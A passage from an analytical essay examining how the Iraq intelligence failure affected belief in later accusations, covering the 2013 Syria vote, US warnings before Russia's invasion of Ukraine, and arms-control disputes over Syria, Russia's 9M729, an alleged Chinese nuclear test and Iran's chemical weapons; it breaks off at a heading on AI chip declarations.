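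Cameron conceded to MPs that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, according to *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) in Hansard, the official record of parliament. He argued that Syria was different because nobody had to search for the weapons or rely on a particular piece of secret intelligence. There were at least 95 videos of the chemical attack, and the Syrian government accepted that it had happened. He told MPs that there was no "100% certainty" about who was responsible and that they would have to make a judgment.

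Some MPs thought this was not enough. John McDonnell, a Labour opponent of the Iraq war, said that "highly likely" and "some evidence" did not justify risking lives. Angus Robertson of the Scottish National Party wanted definitive evidence, "not just two pages of A4 paper". Richard Ottaway, a Conservative who had sat in the Commons in 2003, said that MPs had heard only part of the story then, and that some of it was inaccurate. He asked the government to publish more intelligence this time.

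McDonnell's objection shows how hard it is for an accuser to recover from a mistake like Iraq. Blair's 2002 dossier had left out the committee's warnings. In 2013 the committee followed the reforms that Butler's inquiry had prompted and said how sure it was, but some MPs treated its honesty about uncertainty as a reason to reject the case.

### Disbelief or reluctance to fight

Most of the doubts in the debate were about what an attack would achieve. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary during the invasion of Iraq, said the intelligence failure had "raise[d] the bar" for military action. He thought Assad's government was probably guilty, though he reminded the Commons that the evidence against Saddam had also seemed strong. He mainly objected that Cameron had not explained what the strikes were for or what Britain would do if they failed. Ottaway wanted to see more intelligence but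 voted with the government because he thought doing nothing would be worse.

The voting figures also suggest that disbelief was not the main reason for the defeat. If all 220 supporters of Labour's amendment also voted against Cameron's motion, only about 65 MPs opposed both. Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy*, point out that the great majority of MPs cast a vote that kept military force possible. They attribute the result mainly to divisions within the governing parties and Cameron's poor preparation. Thirty Conservatives and ten of their Liberal Democrat coalition partners voted against the government, and many of the wavering MPs had not met privately with ministers.

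*Pacifism or Pragmatism?* (Watson, 2018), a study for the Oxford Research Group, drew on interviews with MPs and a count of the words they used in the debate. MPs mentioned Iraq 100 times, "evidence" 114 times, "intelligence" 83 times, and "strategy" or "objective" 70 times. The counts show what MPs were thinking about, but they don't explain the vote, since supporters of the motion also talked about Iraq and evidence. Watson concluded that MPs were unconvinced by Cameron's strategy but had not turned against military action in general.

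Kaarbo and Kenealy found that some MPs cited Iraq as an argument against another costly war in the Middle East, but that most references to Iraq were about how governments should make such decisions. MPs who raised this second concern wanted better-tested intelligence, fuller legal advice and more time for the UN. Many also disliked voting to what they took to be an American timetable, which *Interpreting the Syria vote* (Strong 2015) calls an "ominous echo" of the debates over Iraq. An MP could hold any of these views and still believe that Assad's forces had fired the sarin.

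Iraq may still have decided the result. Cameron would have won if seven of his opponents had changed sides, so almost any of these causes could have been enough to defeat him. Iraq had also weakened his position before the debate began. He told MPs he had warned Obama that Britain would have to proceed in steps because Iraq had damaged public confidence. This approach gave opponents time to organise, and it meant asking MPs to support military action in principle before they knew what the action would be.

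The reluctance did not last. In September 2014 MPs approved air strikes in Iraq against Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of the country. In April 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria after another chemical attack and asked for parliament's support only afterwards. She won the vote, partly because some Conservative MPs had changed sides since 2013, according to British Politics and Policy at LSE's *UK intervention in Syria* (2021). Memories of Iraq persisted in 2018, so they cannot fully explain Cameron's defeat in 2013.

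Obama put off his own strikes after the British vote and asked Congress for approval. Before it voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to declare its chemical weapons and give them up.

### What Washington and London disclosed about Ukraine

American agencies concluded in the autumn of 2021 that the Russian troops gathering near Ukraine might be there for a full invasion. The United States told other governments first. In early November Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at a climate summit in Glasgow, and the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to tell the Kremlin what the United States knew. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO allies in Brussels later that month. Public disclosures followed, many within days or weeks of one another.

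| Date | What became public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops | Russia invaded on 24 February with a force of roughly that size |
| 14 January 2022 | Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own allies in eastern Ukraine as a pretext | Russian-backed separatists reported Ukrainian attacks in mid-February, and journalists found signs that some were staged |
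| 22 January | Britain said Moscow was considering a former Ukrainian MP as the head of a puppet government | Russia never took Kyiv, so events did not test this |
| 3 February | Russia might film a fake Ukrainian atrocity, using corpses and actors | No such film appeared |
| 11 February | An invasion could begin before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February | It began four days after the Games |
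| 17 February | Blinken told the Security Council to expect a pretext, emergency meetings in Moscow, missile strikes and an advance on Kyiv | All of these had happened or begun by 24 February |

The Washington Post published the first disclosure after speaking to officials and obtaining an unclassified intelligence document with satellite photographs. Officials announced the others themselves. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

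The claims about the film and the puppet government remain unproven. American officials could say that Russia dropped a plan because they had exposed it. This may be true, but they could say the same about any prediction that failed. Hundreds of thousands of people, however, saw the forecast of the invasion itself come true.

### Why allies doubted the warning

Britain, Poland and the Baltic states accepted the American conclusion early, but French and German officials mostly expected Putin to stop short of a full invasion, partly because of the Iraq intelligence failure. François Heisbourg, a French security expert who has advised his government, told The Washington Post in 2022 that officials had considered American intelligence prone to political manipulation. Shaun Walker's 2026 Guardian report on the failure to believe the warnings quoted a European minister and a British attaché on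 Iraq.

Journalists also raised the Iraq failure. When the State Department's spokesman described the alleged plan for a fake film on 3 February, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. The spokesman said the evidence was the declassified information he had just announced. Lee replied that he remembered the claims about Iraq's weapons, and that officials had also said Kabul would not fall. Kabul had fallen less than six months earlier, so doubters had a more recent American mistake to cite.

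The Iraq failure cannot explain which governments believed the American warning in 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine. Britain and Poland believed it, although both had joined the invasion of Iraq because of the false claims. France and Germany doubted it. They had opposed the Iraq war, though they too had suspected that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and being right about the war may have made them more confident in their own judgment. There are also simpler explanations. British agencies had their own intelligence and saw more of the American material than most allies did. Poland and the Baltic states had long feared a Russian attack, while Germany bought much of its gas from Russia and had spent years negotiating with Putin.

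The doubters also had a reasonable argument about Putin's interests. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, so the new build-up could have been another attempt to extract concessions. The force looked too small to occupy a country of more than 40 million people. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. His own services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options.

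Those who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine were right about how damaging an invasion would be, but they wrongly assumed that Putin saw it as they did. Similarly, several people in London had doubts about Ghouta because they could not see why Assad would use sarin with UN inspectors nearby. In 2002, the same kind of reasoning had made American analysts suspect Iraq, because they could not see why a government with nothing to hide would behave as Saddam's did. In all three cases, people gave too much weight to what they would have done in the other leader's place.

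Zelensky's doubts are harder to interpret. In late January 2022, he complained that talk of war was causing panic and harming the economy. That August, he told The Washington Post that warning Ukrainians earlier would have cost the country $7 billion a month and helped Russia conquer it quickly. This suggests that he may have believed the warnings more than he admitted. But Radio Svoboda's Zoriana Stepanenko reported that he has also said he had not expected a full-scale invasion. Some Ukrainian intelligence officers took the threat more seriously, so the allies had no single Ukrainian view to follow.

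### How the method differed from 2003

Powell made the main public case against Iraq in a single speech six weeks before the war. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, officials released information over nearly three months, and anyone could compare each claim with what Russia did next. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps, and people in Russia filmed trains carrying tanks towards the border. The images and videos let outsiders check that the troops were there, though they didn't show what Putin intended.

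The warning about Ukraine was easier to test, which mattered even more. Blinken predicted an invasion within days that everyone would be able to see, and his forecast would have looked wrong if Russia had not invaded by the spring of 2022. The American accusation against Iraq concerned hidden weapons, so inspectors could not disprove it by finding nothing.

Even this test was imperfect, because the disclosures were partly meant to stop the invasion. If Putin had called it off, the United States might have been right about his plan but seemed to have raised a false alarm. Blinken accepted this risk on 17 February when he addressed the Security Council, where Powell had presented the case against Iraq. He acknowledged that some people were recalling earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. He said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one, and that the United States would gladly accept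 the criticism if Russia did not invade.

The United States was also asking allies for less than it had in 2003. In December Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, and he did not ask allies to send theirs. He wanted them to prepare sanctions, arm Ukraine and strengthen NATO's eastern members. A government that thought an invasion unlikely could still agree to impose sanctions if one happened, since it would not have to impose them if the Americans were wrong. A government that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq could not reverse it when the alleged weapons were not found.

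Britain prepared sanctions and also sent anti-tank weapons in January 2022. In an interview in Freedman and Freedman's *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami* (2026), Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, who led the British armed forces when the weapons were sent, said "extraordinary intelligence" had helped the government decide on its early support for Ukraine.

### Whether the disclosures worked

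*Coercive Disclosure* (2023), by Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, treats disclosures like these as a way to pressure an adversary by publishing its secrets. The pressure did not prevent the invasion, perhaps because Putin had already made up his mind or did not think exposure would harm him much.

Researchers have been more positive about the effect on other audiences. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *Open Secrets* (2023) that the releases made it harder for Russia to use a false pretext and for other countries to stay uninvolved. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (2022), the intelligence scholars Huw Dylan and Thomas Maguire also saw benefits, but warned that publishing intelligence can endanger sources and tempt governments to use it selectively.

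The effect of the warnings is difficult to separate from that of the invasion. Western governments agreed on severe sanctions within days of 24 February, and Russian columns heading for Kyiv might have produced the same agreement without any warning. The warnings probably made the response faster, because officials had spent weeks drafting the sanctions. They had less effect on what governments believed before the attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. By contrast, AFP's *'We knew': NATO chief looks back at Russia's Ukraine invasion* (2023) reported that Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, went to bed the night before knowing what was coming.

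The forecast improved the reputation of American and British intelligence among officials who had doubted it. Burkhard admitted the French mistake within two weeks of the invasion, and the head of French military intelligence lost his post that month. But the Americans had wrongly expected the Russian army to take Kyiv quickly, and members of Congress later asked why the agencies had misjudged both armies. Officials learned in 2022 that the United States could discover Russian military plans. They had less reason to conclude that it would be equally good at finding hidden weapons in another country.

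There is little sign that the correct American forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine restored trust among the wider public. In Chaudoin and Lim's 2024 experiment, more than two years after the invasion, the American accusation of Russian war crimes in Ukraine made people slightly less convinced that the crimes had occurred. The experiment did not measure trust before 2022, so trust could have been even lower then. But if the forecast had restored American credibility with these audiences, an accusation about the same war should have been one of the easiest to believe.

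## Later accusations that a state broke or under-reported its obligations

The attacks on Ghouta and Ukraine were publicly visible, but an accusation that a state has broken an arms agreement or filed an incomplete declaration usually concerns something hidden, as the American accusations against Iraq did. Since 2013 Washington has made or supported four prominent accusations of this kind: that Syria kept undeclared chemical weapons, that Russia built a missile forbidden by treaty, that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon, and that Iran has an undeclared chemical weapons programme. The accusations against Syria and Russia were true. Those against China and Iran remain unproven in public, and Iran's accusers do not all allege the same thing.

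### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks declarations under the treaty. Foreign ships took the chemicals away in 2014, and the OPCW eventually confirmed that nothing Syria had declared remained.

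The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was complete. According to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), OPCW staff had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involved "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified chemical warfare agents" and munitions. UN inspectors had kept a similar list of unresolved issues for Iraq, where searchers later found no stockpile.

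The evidence against Syria was better. Flatoff (2026) notes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syrian forces attacked civilians with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Syria's declared chemicals had left the country three years earlier, so it must have kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more. Nothing comparable happened in Iraq while inspectors were looking for its weapons.

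People cited Iraq in Syria's defence anyway. Hours after American missiles hit a Syrian air base in retaliation for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Bolivia's ambassador to the UN, Sacha Llorenti, held up a large photograph of Powell and his vial in the Security Council. Russia, Syria's main ally, insisted that all the chemical weapons were gone. Its ambassador accused the OPCW's experts of "echoing baseless accusations", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia*.

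Rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, and from March 2025 the new government helped the OPCW search for chemical weapons. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. In August 2025 its inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in them. In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the munitions were rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

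Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of declared Syrian weapons for the first time since 2014 when it confirmed that these bombs had been destroyed. Ibrahim (2026), in the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, also quoted the OPCW's head as saying that a team had found more suspected weapons equipment in early November.

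Fernando Arias, who led the OPCW when the munitions came to light, said they confirmed its assessment since 2014 that Assad's government had withheld information, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. He was right that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but the finds do not yet show that Syria kept quantities as large as the OPCW feared. The 42 bombs could account for only a small part of what the 19 open issues might cover.

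Syria may never close the remaining gaps in its chemical weapons declaration, even with a government that wants to. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and inspectors had to leave for several weeks in 2026 because of the war with Iran. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. If this had happened under Assad, most foreign governments would have taken it as proof of concealment.

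When the Security Council discussed the munitions in June 2026, Britain called them further proof that Assad had deceived the world. China wanted the Council to close the issue. Russia said the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and told the organisation's supporters to "cool their ardour". Russia's position had not changed even though inspectors now had bombs and rockets, so earlier American mistakes were probably not the reason for it.

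### Russia's 9M729 missile

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed each side to inspect the other, but the inspections ended in 2001. In July 2014, when the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, no international inspectors could go there to investigate.

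American officials had raised the matter privately with Russia a year earlier. In public they would not name the missile or say when and where Russia had tested it, because those details could have revealed how they knew. Russia replied that it could not answer such a vague charge. Other NATO members were also cautious and took more than four years to endorse the accusation fully.

| Date | What the allies said together | What had happened shortly before |
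|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Russia should ensure "full and verifiable compliance" | The United States had made the accusation public without naming the missile |
| December 2017 | A Russian missile system raised "serious concerns" | American officials had named it as the 9M729 |
| July 2018 | A violation was "the most plausible assessment" unless Russia gave a credible answer | Russia had admitted that the missile existed but explained little |
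| December 2018 | Russia had developed and deployed a missile that broke the treaty | The United States had explained how Russia tested it, and had said it would leave the treaty |

On 30 November 2018, Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty let either side test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Someone who saw only one kind of test might have thought it legal, but together the tests showed that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Outsiders could not see the flight data, but they could follow the reasoning and ask Russia to answer it.

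Some allies had their own information. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that it could independently confirm the violation. Outsiders could not check whether the Dutch evidence was really independent, and allied services' evidence on Iraq often had not been.

The allies' final statement is imperfect evidence of what they believed, because President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and European governments wanted Russia to take the blame for its collapse. But they had come close to the same conclusion in July, when most of them still hoped to save the treaty and had good reason to avoid accusing Russia of breaking it. By then they had seen more of the American evidence, and Russia had damaged its case by first denying that it had a new missile and then admitting that it did.

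In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies declined the invitation to attend. Their officials could have learned little about the range by looking at a canister, but their absence made it easier for Russia to say that nobody wanted an answer. The United States left the treaty that August.

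Better evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Ukraine's foreign minister had said Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country. A Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, and Reuters saw photographs of wreckage marked with the missile's designation. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but a flight of that length would far exceed the maximum range Russia had claimed for the missile.

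### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes of TNT. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and neither has the United States. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) states that the United States had expressed concern about Chinese testing before but had never directly accused China of violating its obligations under this treaty.

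Eleven days later, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that the test had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had produced a seismic signal of about magnitude 2.75. This was more useful than most of what Powell told the Security Council in 2003, because anyone with recordings from the region could look for the signal.

The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring stations at first said it had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On the day Yeaw spoke, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart". The two statements are compatible because the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and Floyd said both events were far too small for his staff to judge their cause from these data alone.

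NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal at 9:18 from the region of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The signal was stronger in compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, than in shear waves, which shake it from side to side. Explosions often show this pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

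DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its force reaches the surrounding rock. Decoupling has reduced an explosion's apparent size by a factor of up to 70 in a salt dome. American scientists estimated in 2012 that the factor would be only 20 to 40 in harder rock.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for the signal of June 2020. One formula that seismologists have used for explosions in hard rock is:

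magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotonnes)

By this formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 5 tonnes of TNT. If China had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, it would have been roughly 100 to 200 tonnes. The formula is unreliable for such small events, but by this estimate the signal fits the American account, as well as a small earthquake or a conventional explosion.

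Satellite images did not settle whether China had conducted a test. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that China might have used another part of the site or tested in one of these tunnels without leaving visible traces. American agencies may have evidence that neither seismologists nor commercial satellites can supply.

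Even that evidence might leave room for argument about what counts as a test. China is free to conduct experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and an analyst could mistake one for a small nuclear explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggested that a permitted safety experiment could have gone wrong, as an American one did in 1957 when it unexpectedly yielded 500 tonnes.

Inspectors have no right to examine the ground until the treaty is in force. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, reported that no other government had confirmed the charge by mid-February 2026. The paper noted that authorised members of Congress had not disputed the intelligence, and took this as a sign that the agencies were confident in it. But most members of Congress also accepted the agencies' confident estimate on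 Iraq in 2002.

Independent experts who doubted the charge recalled that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. That error is a closer precedent than Iraq because analysts had misread the same kind of evidence.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China could make this argument without citing Iraq, because President Trump had said the previous October that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before he accused China. The timing gives other governments a reason to ask for more evidence, though it does not make the accusation false.

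### What happens when intelligence goes through inspectors

In each of these disputes the United States had to decide how much secret evidence to reveal. Satellites and informants are good at finding the first signs of cheating, while international inspectors can visit a site and have more legitimacy. Acton (2014) therefore argued in *International Verification and Intelligence* that arms control depends on intelligence agencies sharing what they know with inspectors, although this carries risks for both sides.

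A government that publishes evidence that another state is cheating may lose the source, but it may persuade nobody if it keeps the evidence secret. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued that an international body can help solve this problem if it can receive secret intelligence, act on it and keep it confidential.

Carnegie and Carson's main example was the IAEA after it failed to notice Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War. In the early 1990s the agency began to use more intelligence from its member states and to protect it better. Carnegie and Carson gathered data on what governments had given the agency and looked at countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. They found that after the changes governments shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Better protection probably encouraged sharing.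 It is harder to know how much it reduced the number of facilities, because the Cold War had just ended and the IAEA was gaining wider inspection powers at about the same time.

An early case, involving North Korea, shows how inspectors can combine their own evidence with intelligence from a rival government. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The United States then supplied satellite photographs that appeared to show North Korea disguising a nuclear waste site. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the photographs to its governing board in a closed meeting, and the board demanded access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

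The dispute over Iran's past nuclear work lasted much longer. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that they said came from a stolen Iranian laptop. The documents described tests of high explosives and work on fitting a new payload, apparently nuclear, into a missile. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not answer documents it had not received. The complaint had merit, because the governments that supplied the documents would not let the IAEA give Iran copies of many of them.

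ElBaradei, who still led the IAEA, was wary of relying on such material only two years after the forged Niger papers. In November 2011, under his successor, Yukiya Amano, the agency published a detailed account. The agency said that more than ten member states had contributed information, that it had also drawn on its own inquiries, and that the material was "overall, credible". In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

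In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later named another building, in the city's Turquzabad district, where he said Iran had kept nuclear equipment. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. These laboratory results were evidence even if Israel had forged the documents. By May 2025 the IAEA had concluded that this building and two other undeclared sites were connected with a secret programme that Iran had pursued until the early 2000s.

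Passing intelligence to inspectors can also clear a state, as it should have cleared Iraq of the nuclear charge in 2003. But it can correct a false accusation only if the accusing government accepts the inspectors' findings.

Carnegie and Carson also acknowledged that a government can influence which countries the inspectors investigate by choosing which secrets to share, and that the public cannot see what it has left out. An accused state may then treat the inspectors as working for its enemies. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. The timing made this claim easy to believe in Tehran, although the undeclared uranium was real.

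### Iran's chemical weapons

In November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, accused Iran of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme. He said Iran had never reported sending chemical weapons to Libya in the 1980s, and cited chemical-filled shells and bombs of Iranian origin as further evidence, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). He also said the United States was concerned that Iran was developing chemicals for offensive use that act on the central nervous system.

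Iran's declaration could have left out information about Libya even if Iran had no chemical weapons in 2018. The Algemeiner's *Iran Says US Claims on Tehran Chemical Weapons ‘Groundless’* (2018) reported that Iran called the charge groundless and said Washington wanted to distract attention from its support for Israel's chemical arsenal. Israel neither confirms nor denies having chemical weapons.

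The American charge became more specific over time. In July 2025, the American ambassador to the OPCW, Nicole Shampaine, cited leaked Iranian documents describing a military university's work on grenades that would spread medetomidine, an anaesthetic (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*). The United States had publicly concluded in 2024 that this work was part of a chemical weapons programme. Israel went further at the same meeting, where its representative, Yaron Wax, said that Iran now appeared to have produced munitions based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid (*Statement by Mr. Yaron Wax*, 2025).

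After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Defense News reported that American officials had not in decades accused Iran of having a significant stockpile of nerve agents. Jim Lamson, who had analysed Iran for the CIA for 23 years, told the publication that Iran probably wanted the ability to make chemical weapons quickly if it decided to. He saw no sign of an offensive programme with agents in production and the means to deliver them.

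FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, was more alarmed. Its memo *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) said that Israel and several Western allies shared the American assessment that Iran had long had an illicit programme. Their agreement did not establish what the programme had produced.

The New York Times reported on 3 November 2026 that Israeli officials had told the United States that Iran was considering using chemical weapons. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, *Iran may use chemical weapons, Israel warns US, but officials doubt intelligence*, the Israelis believed that Iran was rapidly developing the means to put chemical weapons on missiles or smuggle them into another country. They called this a more urgent threat than Iran's nuclear ambitions. American intelligence agencies largely agreed that Iran was developing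 chemical weapons but disagreed about whether its leaders would use them, particularly if nobody attacked Iran again.

Some American officials took Israel's warning seriously. Others suspected that Netanyahu's government was trying to draw President Trump back into large-scale fighting. Gulf officials objected that Israel had given them its conclusions without the evidence, according to a regional official cited in Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons* (2026).

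Israel's behaviour also raised doubts, because it had not resumed handing out gas masks to civilians, as NV's *Israel warns US Iran may use chemical weapons, but officials skeptical* (2026) noted. The day after the newspaper report, a senior Israeli defence official said that Iran had "no chemical capability that poses a threat to the State of Israel" at that point. Yehoshua (2026), in *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says*, took this to mean that Iran had made some progress but was not yet a danger. The statement could be consistent with the claim about fentanyl munitions, since a grenade that incapacitates protesters is of little use against a country 1,000 kilometres away, but it is harder to reconcile with the urgency of the warning to Washington.

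The lack of gas masks suggests that Israel did not expect an attack soon, but their presence would not have shown that the weapons existed. Lamson recalled that before the 2003 invasion, American troops and Israeli civilians had protective equipment against Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist.

On 18 November Fox News broadcast an interview in which Trump said there was "indication that Iran is looking at gases, looking at bio", because the United States had blocked its way to nuclear weapons. He was accusing Iran of exploring chemical or biological weapons, not of having them or planning to use them. *Trump Warns Tehran After 'Indications of Chemical Weapons'* (Khatib, 2026) says that the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service had visited Washington five days earlier and reportedly brought intelligence on Iran's chemical and biological programmes. Trump may have been repeating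 what the Israelis had told his government. Unless American officials say that they have their own evidence, his statement does not count as independent support for Israel's claim.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied the next day that the United States was following "the same fraudulent script" as in 2003, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran rejects Donald Trump claims of chemical, biological weapons*. He described Powell's vial as a lasting symbol of deception and asked whether the world had learned anything. CBS News' *Trump says next move on Iran may not come until 2027* reported on 20 November that the United States and Israel were considering a new assault, although Trump said he was in no hurry. Baghaei's comparison was fair as a warning against starting a war on secret evidence, but his reply did not explain the shipments to Libya or the documents about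 anaesthetic grenades.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offered a way to test the American charge before the war. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state, which may not refuse. No government used this right in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States did not use it after accusing Iran in 2018, perhaps because Iran stood to gain more from an inspection that found nothing than to lose from one that found a violation. Israel could not have used it because it has never ratified the treaty. Such an inspection would be very difficult to carry out during a war.

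The accusation has had little visible effect on Iran's standing at the OPCW. In its reply to the United States, Iran (2025) noted that the OPCW's Asian members had unanimously chosen it for a seat on the executive council from 2026 to 2028. Regional groups often fill such seats by rotation or bargaining, so this does not mean they thought Iran innocent.

### Whether Iraq changed what governments believed

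Governments rarely say whether the Iraq intelligence failure made them doubt a later accusation or only gave them an argument for a position they already held, but how they respond to better evidence gives some indication.

Russia seems to have defended Syria because Assad's government was its partner in a war, and better evidence did not change its position. Llorenti may have been sincere when he held up the photograph of Powell, and his argument against acting before an investigation was reasonable. But the intelligence failure over Iraq had no bearing on whether Syria had kept sarin, and the OPCW could see that Syria's declaration was incomplete without anyone having to trust American intelligence.

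The NATO allies did not take the first American statement about the 9M729 missile on trust, but they grew firmer in backing the accusation as they learned more. Memories of Iraq may have contributed to their caution, but they had other good reasons for it. The Americans had disclosed little, and Europe stood to lose a treaty that kept a class of nuclear missiles off the continent. France and Germany, which had opposed the invasion of Iraq, both joined the conclusion that Russia was in breach.

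China cited the American wish to resume testing as a reason to doubt the charge, and sceptical experts cited the 1997 earthquake. Assuming that the Americans are honest or dishonest cannot settle the dispute, because even an honest analyst could misread so faint a signal. The Iraq failure may still have made some governments slower to endorse the charge, but there is no clear public evidence that it did.

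The best evidence that Iraq affected whether people believed later accusations comes from Washington. Israel's warning about Iran reminded some American officials of the mistakes of 2002. They heard the warning in private, so they did not need a slogan to reject it. But their suspicion of Netanyahu's motives might have been enough to make them doubt it, even if they had not remembered Iraq. For Iran's government, by contrast, the memory of Iraq changed the argument it made but probably nothing else. Tehran denied the American charge in 2018 by pointing to Israel's arsenal, and denied the new claims in 2026 by pointing to Powell.

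| Question | Syria's declaration | Russia's 9M729 | China's alleged test | Iran's chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the accusers allege? | Syria had left weapons and chemicals out | Russia had built and deployed a forbidden missile | China had secretly tested a nuclear device in June 2020 | United States: an incomplete declaration and work on incapacitating agents. Israel: preparations for possible use |
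| What did they show? | Gaps in the declaration, and later samples and munitions | Little at first; the missile's name in 2017 and an account of its tests in 2018 | The time and magnitude of a seismic signal | United States: Libyan transfers and leaked documents. Israel: conclusions without evidence, according to a regional official |
| Who could check? | The OPCW, with full cooperation only after Assad fell | No inspectors after 2001; allies with their own intelligence | Seismologists, but the signal was too weak to identify | The OPCW, but the United States requested no inspection |
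| Who believed it? | Most Western governments; Russia did not | All NATO allies by December 2018 | No other government had confirmed it by mid-February 2026 | Several Western allies accepted that there was a programme; some American and Gulf officials doubted Israel's warning |
| What proved true? | The declaration was incomplete; the full amount is unknown | The missile could fly far beyond 500 km | Unresolved | Unresolved; no public evidence of a stockpile or a decision to use one |
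| What part did Iraq play? | A rebuttal | Possibly some early caution | None that is visible | A rebuttal for Iran; a source of doubt for some American officials |

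## An accusation that an AI chip declaration is incomplete

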